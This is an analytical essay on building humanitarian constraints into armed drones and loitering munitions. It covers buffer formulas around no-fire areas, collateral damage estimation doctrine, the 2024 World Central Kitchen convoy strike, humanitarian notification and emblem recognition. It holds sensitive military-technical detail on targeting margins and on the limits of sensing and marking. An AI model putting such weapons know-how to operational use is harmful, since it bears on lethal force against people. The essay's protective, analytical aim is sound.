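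A no-fire area, unlike a keep-out zone, lets the drone fly over a hospital to observe. If the drone is armed, a faulty release mechanism could drop the weapon on the roof. Under the U.S. Army and Marine Corps' *Range Safety* (2025), crews do not set the final weapon switch until the aircraft is where an accidentally released weapon would land inside the range. A drone could apply a similar rule by locking its weapon whenever a release would violate the no-fire area, without restricting its route.

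### A buffer measured from the aim point

The earlier rule for a no-fire area allowed a strike if its effects stay outside the zone. The simplest way to check this is to measure the distance *d* from the aim point to the nearest edge and permit the strike only if

*d* ≥ *R* + *k* · σ,

where *R* is the radius of the weapon's effects, σ is its delivery error and *k* is the safety multiple. With an effects radius of 100 metres, an error of 20 metres and a multiple of three, the aim point must be at least 100 + 3 × 20 = 160 metres outside. The strike on the mortar, at 120 metres, fails.

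The software can do this with its existing polygon test by expanding the no-fire area by 160 metres on every side and checking whether the aim point is inside the expanded area. A drone that carries two kinds of weapon needs a separate expanded area for each.

The multiple of the standard deviation used in the buffer determines how much risk remains. If misses follow a bell curve, about 1 weapon in 740 lands more than three standard deviations towards the edge. Cutting that to one in a million takes a multiple of about 4.75, which widens the buffer by only 35 metres, to 195 metres. However, the bell curve leaves out guidance failures. If one weapon in 100 lost its guidance, such failures would be more than seven times as common as the misses that the 160-metre buffer does not cover, and adding 35 metres would do little about them.

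The delivery error also has to include uncertainty about the target's location. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) combines the two by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, so a delivery error of 12 metres and a target location error of 16 metres give a total of 20 metres. If jamming made the drone less sure of its own position and the target location error rose to 48 metres, the total would be about 49 metres and the buffer would have to grow to nearly 250 metres. A buffer fixed before take-off would then be much too small.

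Choosing *R* also means choosing an acceptable risk, because fragments thin out with distance instead of stopping at a line. For the early stages of its method, the American instruction sets the radius at the distance where a person standing in the open would have less than a 10 per cent chance of serious wounds. A no-fire area bars effects without giving any such figure. Engineers who borrow a published radius are deciding that a risk just under 10 per cent does not count as an effect, and the commander who issued the order may disagree.

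Staff may also have allowed for weapon effects when they drew the no-fire area. If the 400 metres around the hospital already include that allowance, adding another 160 metres extends the radius to 560 metres and nearly doubles the closed ground. Storing the hospital's outline separately from the no-fire area would let each weapon's software add its own buffer once. Staff would have to record why they chose 400 metres, since the reason may have been something else, such as keeping an ambulance route clear.

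For an engagement area, or any other box that has to contain the effects, the margin goes inside the boundary instead of outside. A 160-metre margin along every side leaves about 71 per cent of a two-kilometre square for aim points, but only 13 per cent of a 500-metre square.

Moving targets need a further allowance. Suppose a truck is 300 metres outside the no-fire area and driving towards it at 10 metres a second, and the weapon takes 20 seconds to arrive. The truck will be 100 metres from the edge at impact, so a check that passed at release will no longer hold. The Joint Chiefs of Staff let analysts draw the radius outwards from protected buildings along the target's possible route and check whether the target will be clear of those zones when the weapon detonates. In this example, the truck would have to be 360 metres away at release.

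### How forces already allow for weapon effects

Armed forces faced this problem long before drones, and they use different methods for training ranges, their own troops and civilians.

On a training range, planners draw a danger zone for every weapon and keep people out of it. The zone accounts for inaccuracy, failures and ricochets as well as the explosion. *Guidance on the Development of Weapon Danger Areas/Zones* (2015), a NATO standard, derives these zones from probability distributions. The American standard for weapons dropped from aircraft allows a one-in-a-million chance that a fragment escapes the zone, although commanders can accept a smaller zone after a risk analysis.

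For troops near a target, planners use risk-estimate distances, the distances from the impact at which a soldier's chance of being incapacitated falls to a set level. The danger-close rule sets that level at 1 in 1,000.

For civilians, American forces use collateral damage estimation. An analyst first confirms that others have identified the target, then works through up to five levels:

1. Draw one large radius that covers almost any conventional weapon in the American inventory. If it contains nothing that needs protecting, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops.
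2. Otherwise, repeat the check with the smaller radius for guided weapons in general.
3. Repeat it for particular weapons.
4. Repeat it with restrictions on how the weapon detonates, which shrink the radius further.
5. If people or buildings are still inside, estimate the casualties. If the figure exceeds the limit in force, the decision goes to a higher commander.

The casualty limit may have changed, since the Pentagon removed its standard cut-off value from doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily.

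| Method | Risk it accepts | What people are expected to do |
|---|---|---|
| Danger zone on a range | One chance in a million that a fragment escapes | Clear the ground, watch the firing and stop if a round gets out |
| Danger-close limit | A 1 in 1,000 chance of incapacitating a soldier | Report where the troops are; their commander must accept any higher risk |
| Collateral damage estimate, levels 1 to 3 | Just under a 10 per cent chance of serious wounds at the edge of the radius | Check recent images, explain the assumptions and weigh the result |

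The figures are not directly comparable, because a danger zone limits how often anything escapes it, while the other two concern a person at a given distance. A programmer who copied a radius from one method to another would badly misjudge the risk. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that their method accepts more risk than training does.

Each method also relies on people in ways that a radius in a database does not show. Danger zones are adequate only when the equipment works and trained people follow the published procedures, and the U.S. Army and Marine Corps state that the zones "should not account for human error". On their ranges, drone crews must suspend firing immediately if they lose contact with range control. An armed force that wants a drone to keep attacking without a link cannot borrow the danger zone and assume that the range's safety record comes with it. (Units in combat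 can treat the range rules as advice.)

In collateral damage estimation, the analyst must tell the commander if the images are more than 90 days old and explain any uncertainties in the steps used to reduce the risk. When time is short, a controller or aircrew can make a quick estimate by voice, which the instruction calls a degraded mode. Software could do the arithmetic faster and more reliably, but it would detect fewer of the conditions that make an estimate wrong.

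Those things include weapon malfunctions, passing cars and pedestrians, and secondary explosions, none of which the American method accounts for. If a drone hits a truck full of ammunition 170 metres from the no-fire area, the truck's explosion may do more damage than the weapon, while the drone's log shows full compliance.

It also does not require an estimate for direct-fire guns, including those on gunships, because the danger comes mainly from scattered rounds. An engineer encoding a gun's footprint would therefore need data on how widely its rounds scatter more than a blast radius.

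The Joint Chiefs of Staff say in a footnote that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target. A buffer does not protect a hospital or other site that nobody has marked, as the strikes in Belgrade and Minab showed.

### Estimates that inform a decision and limits that block one

Official doctrine treats these estimates as advice. The American instruction warns that nobody should use the method as the only reason to delay fire on a lawful target, and that it does not limit self-defence. CICDE (2014), the French centre for joint doctrine, describes its version as a decision-support tool "rather than a restrictive framework". NATO (2016) asks for "particular care" near entities on the no-strike list, which falls well short of a ban. (The United States entered a reservation to that paragraph because it derives the duty to minimise collateral damage from proportionality,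 not from distinction.)

If engineers turned every such estimate into a hard constraint, they would change its purpose. An ordinary house inside the radius does not make a strike unlawful, and the commander is supposed to weigh the expected harm to it against the military advantage. But a no-fire area is an order that already forbids effects inside it, so a hard buffer around it enforces the commander's decision.

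For other buildings, the software could treat a "high" estimate as a reason to ask a person. Similarly, the American rule for national borders requires special approval for a target if planners cannot keep the weapon's effects from crossing the border. If nobody can answer because the link is down, the drone should hold fire unless a commander accepted that risk for that target before launch.

### When the vehicle is the weapon

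A loitering munition flies like a drone and ends its flight by exploding. Its position matters much more than that of a drone carrying a separate weapon, because an engine failure over the hospital would bring the warhead down with the airframe. A no-fire area therefore has to work partly as a keep-out zone for the munition, with a buffer that covers how far it could glide or drift after a failure.

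How strict that zone should be depends on the fuze. If the warhead stays unarmed until the final dive, a crash in the town before then is bad but probably does not cause an explosion. *L-297 Loitering Munitions*, from MSIAC, NATO's munitions-safety centre, examines how the rules for arming overlap with airworthiness certification, which concerns whether the aircraft can fly safely. Small expendable munitions follow one path through the standards, and larger ones also need parts of the airworthiness process. A reviewer who considered only the flight software or only the fuze could miss a failure in one that the other makes worse.

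Calling off an attack is also harder, because a single-use munition that breaks off its attack, like the bombs in the Golden Horde test, still has to come down somewhere with its explosive on board.

Some munitions may be unable to receive an abort order. *Loitering Munitions (Explosive UAVs)*, from the Israeli security think tank INSS, lists a data link as mandatory only for munitions that use electro-optical guidance and as optional for others. Without a link, whether the munition aborts depends on what its sensors detect and what its operators loaded.

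Under the figures above, a ditching point should be at least 160 metres from every no-fire area, and from people in general. The range rules offer a model, because they require range authorities to designate places where aircraft can jettison faulty munitions, and to site them to protect people if one explodes. Drone crews must also tell range safety staff in advance where an aircraft will circle if it loses its link.

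The software also has to make the munition leave early enough to reach that point, even if a target seems about to appear. At 40 metres a second, flying to a point six kilometres away takes 150 seconds of battery, plus an allowance for wind.

Aborting during the final dive may no longer help. If the munition can shift its impact point by only 50 metres in the last few seconds and its effects reach 100 metres, turning away moves the explosion but does not spare the people near the target. The designer can add a fuze that the software can make safe in flight, or set a decision point high enough for the munition to pull out. The check on the aim point has to be right before the munition passes that point.

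Recoverable munitions would ease the problem. Shephard Media's *Teledyne FLIR white paper provides guidance on reusable loitering munitions* (2025) quotes a Teledyne FLIR official as saying that the fuze on the company's Rogue 1 lets the operator disarm and recover the munition during or after flight. The Washington Times (2025) reports the company's claim that such drones can turn round if no target appears or the mission changes. Both claims come from the seller, and disarming, as described, depends on an operator. A munition that has lost its link would need to disarm itself and fly to a landing place unaided, possibly over the troops who launched it.

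### Buffers that close a town

The main military objection is that buffers wide enough to be safe can leave nowhere to fire. In a town of four square kilometres with 20 protected sites scattered at random, each treated as a point, a 160-metre buffer would close about a third of the town. A larger weapon with an effects radius of 300 metres and the same error would need a 360-metre buffer, which would close about 87 per cent. An enemy who learns this can put mortars beside clinics and schools, where the drones cannot strike them, and the troops under fire will suffer more casualties.

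Supporters of hard buffers reply that the result depends on the weapon. With an effects radius of 20 metres and an error of 5 metres, the buffer is 35 metres and the same 20 sites close about 2 per cent of the town. Collateral damage estimation similarly starts with a coarse radius and narrows it at later levels as the analyst restricts the choice and use of weapons. A constraint that rules out a large bomb everywhere in a town may be correct for that bomb.

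This reply is sound but limited, because a small weapon may not destroy a target in a strong building, and the force may not have a small weapon nearby. The two exceptions to a no-fire area still apply, but both need a person in contact with the drone. The buffers do close the town to a drone with a large weapon and no such contact, though the ICRC's proposal to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians would have closed it anyway.

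Commanders will also feel pressure to shrink the buffer by lowering *k*. In the first example, lowering *k* from three to one opens up 40 metres around every site and raises the chance that effects cross the edge from 1 in 740 to about 1 in 6. If the software displays this risk beside *k*, the commander at least knows how much risk the extra ground adds.

### What the public record lacks

Outsiders cannot check the radii because the American tables are on a restricted network and, according to Defense Daily, the current edition of the instruction is classified. The 2015 edition describes the method but may not match what staffs use now.

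It is also unclear how well the estimates predict real harm. Defense Daily reports an argument that recalibrating the model could give commanders more freedom where it overestimates civilian casualties and correct it where it underestimates them. It also reports that the Pentagon maintains the process is rigorous and says it updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes. A published comparison of estimates with investigated results, even without naming weapons, would show whether a buffer based on the estimates should be a hard constraint.

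Testing alone cannot establish how often the rarest failures occur. By the rule used earlier for error rates, showing that fewer than 1 weapon in 740 lands beyond the margin takes about 2,200 releases with none landing beyond it, and showing fewer than one in a million takes about three million such releases. Range planners therefore derive their zones from computer models and laboratory data, so the most useful evidence would be how often those models have been wrong.

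The public flight tests of drones measured where the aircraft went. A comparable test of their weapons would have a drone choose whether to release inert weapons near a marked boundary, with its position data degraded on some runs, and record where each weapon landed. For loitering munitions, more basic figures are missing: how many attacks operators or software call off, how many munitions return after an attack is called off, and where the rest come down.

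## Protected people and objects that no map contains

A buffer around a hospital works because the hospital stays where planners marked it. Ambulances and aid convoys move, and families open shelters without telling anyone. A soldier who is wounded or surrenders gains legal protection immediately, often in the middle of an engagement area. Planners cannot draw a boundary in advance that is certain to contain all these people and still leaves a commander room to fight.

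### A fence around an ambulance

An ambulance that drives at 36 kilometres an hour and last reported its position an hour ago may be anywhere within 36 kilometres of that position. A circle of that radius covers about 4,070 square kilometres, more than eleven times the area of the Gaza Strip. Roads limit where the ambulance can be, but a no-fire area this large would still close a whole district to fire to protect one vehicle.

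More frequent reports shrink the circle quickly. The software also has to allow for the weapon's flight time, since the ambulance keeps moving, and for the reach of the weapon's effects. If *v* is the ambulance's top speed, *a* the age of its last report, *f* the flight time and *B* the buffer for effects and delivery errors, the aim point must be at least

*v* × (*a* + *f*) + *B*

from the last reported position. With a 20-second flight and the 160-metre buffer from the earlier example, the distances are:

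| Age of the last report | Distance to keep | Area closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 36.4 km | 4,150 km² |
| 5 minutes | 3.4 km | 35 km² |
| 40 seconds | 760 m | 1.8 km² |
| 2 seconds | 380 m | 0.45 km² |

A single ambulance that reports its position almost continuously would still close about a tenth of a four-square-kilometre town. It also needs a transmitter and a crew that trusts the force receiving the signal, because anyone who can read the signal can find the ambulance. Wounded soldiers and fleeing families have no transmitters.

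### The World Central Kitchen convoy

On the night of 1 April 2024, World Central Kitchen, an American charity that feeds people in wars and disasters, was moving food from a jetty to a warehouse in Gaza. Israeli drones hit three of its vehicles and killed seven people. The charity had sent its planned route, a list of vehicles and photographs of its staff to the Israeli defence ministry's liaison office for Gaza, which passed the approved details to the army's Southern Command.

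The most detailed public account is the *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel’s Response* (2024), which Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, published because one of the dead was Australian. Mark Binskin, a former chief of Australia's armed forces, wrote it after interviewing Israeli officers and watching 90 minutes of unedited drone video without sound. The operations order for the delivery mostly covered the jetty, and the convoy's movements were in an annex that Southern Command sent separately some hours later. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) inquiry found that the details never reached the brigade or the drone operator. The charity's logos were on the vehicle roofs, but the drone operators could not see them in the dark.

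The brigade's officers were therefore watching a convoy they knew little about. A guard from a local security contractor fired into the air from the top of a truck, and the officer directing the brigade's fire took this as a sign that Hamas had hijacked the aid. At the warehouse, the brigade asked to attack the escort vehicles, and higher command refused because the vehicles were too close to the aid trucks. The gunmen then drove north in their own vehicle. A drone operator mistakenly thought someone had put a gun into one of the charity's vehicles, which drove off towards the coast. The drones hit the three vehicles between 23:09 and 23:13. After each of the first two strikes, the survivors moved to the next vehicle.

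The brigade had asked the liaison office about the armed men. The office eventually reached the charity's American headquarters, which got a text message from a worker in Gaza saying that the guards had "fake guns". These exchanges apparently continued after the drones had fired.

The IDF's *Conclusion of the Investigation Into the Incident* (2024) called the strikes a grave mistake and a serious violation of IDF procedures. The army dismissed two officers and reprimanded three. In August 2026, the IDF's *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents* (2026) announced that there would be no criminal case and noted that the vehicles had left the route agreed with the army. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that the brigade never received the route, and Binskin concluded that the officers had decided to attack before the vehicles turned south.

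World Central Kitchen (2026) rejected the decision, saying that the army knew the team's movements and identities in advance and had a clear view of marked vehicles. The charity is right that the army as an institution knew, because the liaison office did, but the claim about visibility contradicts the inquiry's finding about the logos. *WCK's statement about the IDF preliminary investigation* (2024) said the army had acknowledged that the charity's teams followed all the proper communications procedures. But nobody had told the army about armed guards, and the liaison office said it would have refused them. The charity still wants an independent commission. The Australian, Canadian and British foreign ministries called the 2026 decision "shameful", according to Global Affairs Canada's *Israel closing the investigation into strikes on World Central Kitchen convoy* (2026).

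The strikes that night did take place inside a boundary, which the army called a humanitarian fire control zone, where only the division commander could approve an attack. The commander had also ordered an end to strikes around humanitarian convoys for the night, but the brigade staff decided that the order no longer applied once the vehicles had left the warehouse. If the drones' weapons had needed a release code from the division inside that zone, the staff would have had to ask for it instead of acting on their own interpretation. The commander might still have given the code if told that Hamas fighters were in the cars.

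Encoding the commander's order about convoys would have been less reliable. A programmer might have turned it into a moving circle centred on the aid trucks, and escort vehicles that drove out of the circle would have lost their protection, much as they did in the staff's reading.

The army also told Binskin that the brigade broke its rules by not identifying the second and third vehicles again. Binskin thought one person had probably died in the first strike and six in the next two. Software could require a new identification before each weapon release, although officers so sure of their first judgement might have repeated it. Binskin recommended giving the army the charities' GPS positions, using markers that work day and night, and setting up assured real-time communication. He acknowledged that this would take a great deal of trust on both sides.

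### Humanitarian notification

Sending a route to an army in advance is an example of humanitarian notification. *Enhancing the security of civilians in conflict* (Gillard, 2024), a Chatham House paper, describes it as a voluntary arrangement in which aid organisations tell the warring parties where their buildings are and when their convoys will move. In most wars with such a system, the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, collects GPS coordinates and sends them by email or through a shared platform. Médecins Sans Frontières and the Red Cross make their own arrangements.

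A site's legal protection does not depend on whether anyone has notified the warring parties of it or put it on a no-strike list. In 2022 the Saudi-led coalition tried to excuse a strike on a detention facility in Yemen by saying that nobody had notified it of the site.

The lists can also grow too long to use. In Yemen, organisations notified more than 28,000 objects, including cement factories and, at times, restaurants that UN staff visited. Confirming them all at the earlier rate of five minutes each would take an analyst more than a year of full-time work. Chatham House recommends limiting the list to premises that aid organisations control directly. That keeps the list reliable but leaves out places such as a school where families started sleeping last night, which aid workers may not know about.

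Removing an entry is awkward too. If fighters take over a notified warehouse, the aid organisation may want it off the list, but deleting it would alert the other side to the fighters' presence and compromise the organisation's neutrality. One solution is to clean up the whole list at regular intervals without giving reasons. A drone's software should therefore not treat a deletion as evidence that a building has become a target.

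A commander needs to know that every drone unit has received a convoy's route. But if a convoy may not leave until the army acknowledges the notification, the army gains a veto over aid, which Chatham House warns against. The acknowledgement can stay inside the army, with each drone unit confirming to its own headquarters that it has loaded the route.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows repeated attacks on notified or marked convoys:

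- On 2 June 2025, attackers killed five members of a 15-truck convoy near Al Koma, in Sudan. WFP (2025), the UN's food agency, and UNICEF had shared the route, and said that the parties on the ground knew where the trucks were.
- On 12 May 2026, a drone hit a WFP truck in Ukraine's Dnipro region, and other drones hit it again after it had stopped moving. UN Ukraine (2026) said that all the vehicles in the convoy had clear UN markings.
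- On 14 May, two drone strikes badly damaged a marked UN vehicle in the Ukrainian city of Kherson. The head of OCHA (2026) in Ukraine said the mission had notified both sides.

Missing information probably does not explain the Kherson strike, because the pilot of a first-person-view drone watches the target through its camera until impact. Euromaidan Press' *Russians published footage of a drone striking a UN convoy in Kherson* (2026) reports that Russian sources released video of the attack, although the UN said it could not identify who was responsible. Kyiv Post's *Russian Drones ‘Deliberately’ Target UN Aid Convoy in Kherson* cites a Human Rights Watch finding that Russian forces used camera drones in a campaign against civilians there. A notification or a recognition program does not protect a convoy from someone who intends to hit it.

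A New York Times investigation, carried in Asharq Al-Awsat's *The UN Failed to Save Hospitals in Syria*, compiled 182 no-strike sites and found that Russian or Syrian attacks had damaged 27 of them since April. All 27 were hospitals or clinics, and Russia was among the governments that received the no-strike list.

None of this shows whether notification saves lives on balance. The public counts record attacks but not how many notified convoys arrived safely. UN Ukraine (2026) counted 56 incidents from January to April 2026, in which three aid workers died and ten were injured, but did not give the number of missions. *Reviewing Guidance and Perspectives on Humanitarian Notification Systems for Deconfliction* (Bebbington, Fang-Horvath and colleagues, 2022) found "scant evidence-based research" on these systems. If OCHA published the number of notified movements alongside the attacks, researchers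 could at least compare one war with another.

allAfrica's *Aid Workers Under Fire As Drones Reshape Warfare* (2026), a UN News report, says that 350 aid workers died in 2025. Of these, 186 died in Gaza, where aerial bombardment caused 68 per cent of the deaths. Another 71 died in Sudan, most of them from small-arms fire, which better constraints on drones would not have prevented.

### A weapon that can only hold fire

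In *The Humanitarian Imperative for Minimally-Just AI in Weapons* (2021), the Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott propose building some of the protection that maps lack into the weapon itself. They distinguish a machine that could make every ethical decision in an attack, which they consider very difficult to build, from a much simpler one that only recognises what it must not attack. Their standard example is a weapon that detects an unexpected red cross, red crescent or red crystal in the target area and aborts an attack that a person has ordered.

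This resembles half of Arkin's ethical governor. The software never chooses a target, so it can only err by holding fire when it should not or by failing to stop an attack that would have happened without it. Supporters can therefore argue that even a mediocre recogniser is better than none, as long as nobody takes more risks because of it.

The law also assigns a blue triangle on an orange background to civil defence workers, and another marking to cultural property. A person with raised hands or a white flag may be surrendering, and a person lying motionless may be wounded. Gestures are much harder to recognise than emblems because they unfold over time and look different from above. In 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut surrendered to a Ukrainian drone. Its pilots understood his gestures, dropped him a note and led him across the lines. An autonomous drone would need to recognise the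 surrender and then select a response, and holding fire is the only one it could always make.

Published measurements of how well software recognises protected emblems under battlefield conditions are hard to find. Current image-recognition software should easily recognise a clean red cross in a sharp daylight picture. Distance, darkness and dirt make recognition harder, partly because of optical limits. If a camera with a 10-degree field of view takes a 1,280-pixel-wide image of a truck five kilometres away, the image covers about 875 metres from side to side. Each pixel covers 68 centimetres, so a one-metre emblem is less than two pixels wide. Zooming in to one degree makes the emblem about 15 pixels wide, which may be enough to recognise it, but the drone sees very little of what surrounds the truck.

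At night, a painted emblem may not show up on a thermal camera, because such cameras detect heat instead of colour. A technical annex to Additional Protocol I recommends painting the red part of the emblem over a black primer to make it easier to see with infrared instruments, but a charity's stickers may have no such primer.

Testing emblem recognition would cost little compared with testing judgement, since engineers can paint emblems on old vehicles and fly past them. By the rule used earlier, showing a miss rate below 1 per cent takes about 300 trials without a miss. Testing three emblems by day and by night, clean and muddy, at three distances gives 36 combinations, which would take about 10,800 trials if each has to meet that standard.

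### Emblems that transmit

A signal could replace a painted emblem that the camera cannot see. The annex lets medical vehicles and aircraft identify themselves with a flashing blue light, a radio signal or a radar code. Since 2020 the ICRC has also been developing a digital emblem, but mainly to mark the computers of hospitals and aid organisations, so that military hackers can recognise and avoid them. In one design, the Authentic Digital Emblem from researchers at ETH Zurich, a recognised authority signs the emblem cryptographically. An attacker can check that it is genuine without revealing that anyone has looked. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has started work on a common format.

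Adapting this to an ambulance would take more than a signature, because an enemy could record a signed message that only identified the sender as an ambulance and replay it from an ammunition truck. If each signed message included the ambulance's position and the time, a drone could reject a copy sent from another place or an hour later. A drone that stored the authority's public keys could check the signature without a data link.

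Transmitting, like GPS tracking, tells everyone where the ambulance is. Heavy jamming would also drown out the signal, so the drone could not tell an ambulance with a transmitter from a lorry without one. The jamming might come from the drone's own side.

### Objections to machine recognition

Most civilians have no emblem. The red cross and its equivalents mark medical services and the Red Cross movement, not aid charities in general, so a program trained only on those emblems would not have recognised World Central Kitchen's logo even in daylight. Fleeing families usually have no marking, and when they do, it may not protect them. UN Ukraine's *Statement attributable to Richard Ragan* (2026) describes a drone strike on 20 March that killed two women whom aid workers were evacuating in a van with the organisation's logo on its roof.

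**A protective sign may face away from the vehicle.** In February 2024, Israeli troops in Khan Yunis fired a shell at a Médecins Sans Frontières building and killed two women. According to the IDF, the sign was on the front of the building, the troops were behind it, and they lacked up-to-date information that it belonged to the charity. On that account, a recogniser on a tank in the same position would not have seen the sign either.

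**People may disregard protective emblems.** In March 2025, Israeli troops in Tel al-Sultan, in southern Gaza, fired on ambulances, a fire truck and a UN vehicle, killing 15 people. Video from a dead paramedic's phone showed marked vehicles with their emergency lights on. The IDF says that six of the dead belonged to Hamas, and has opened a criminal investigation. The incident involved soldiers on the ground rather than drones, but it shows that people who expect an enemy may fire despite a visible emblem. A machine that held fire until someone lifted the hold would at least require a second decision.

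**The enemy may copy the emblem.** The law forbids fighters to pose as medics in order to attack, but if weapons automatically spare anything marked with a red cross, the enemy has a reason to put one on every ammunition truck. A person who saw evidence of misuse could lift the restriction on attacking a particular vehicle, but a drone without a link to that person would have to spare it. Notification could help reveal widespread copying. If the medical service has notified 30 ambulances and cameras count 200, staff know that something is wrong, though not which vehicles are false. Commanders who kept meeting false emblems would probably switch the recogniser off, leaving real ambulances without its protection.

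**People may take the absence of an alert as permission to attack.** This is probably the most serious objection. Suppose, for illustration, that staff approve attacks on 1,000 vehicles, five of which are marked ambulances mistaken for targets. If the emblem is visible to the drone 60 per cent of the time, and the software recognises 90 per cent of the emblems it can see, it stops 54 per cent of the mistakes, or 2.7 of the five on average. The other 2.3 trigger no alert. If the software also raises false alarms for 1 per cent of the other vehicles, it holds up about ten lawful attacks for people to review.

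When the recogniser finds nothing, the chance that the vehicle is an ambulance falls from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 430, which is far from proof that it isn't one. If staff treat a non-detection as proof and check less carefully, so that 11 ambulances reach the approved list instead of five, the drones will hit slightly more than five on average, a worse result than with no recogniser. A designer can reduce this risk by letting the software display a hold but never a "clear" message, and by keeping non-detections out of the record that staff use to show they verified a target.

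### Where boundaries still help

Boundaries protect unlisted people best when a commander chooses an area where there are none. An empty area on land may not stay empty, partly because people flee into fields and side roads that they would normally avoid. If a reconnaissance drone finds nobody inside the engagement area or within 5 kilometres of its edge, people walking at 4 kilometres an hour need at least 75 minutes to reach it, but cars travelling at 60 kilometres an hour need five. Permission to attack should lapse before those five minutes have passed, unless someone checks again.

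A convoy on a known road can have a temporary no-fire area along its route, if the area allows for delay. World Central Kitchen's trucks finished loading at about 20:30, then waited for permission to move, and its staff were still on the road after 23:00, on a different route from the one they had planned. A corridor that expired at 22:00 would have left them unprotected for the last hour. It would be safer to keep the corridor closed to fire until the convoy reports its arrival, and to include other roads the convoy might take.
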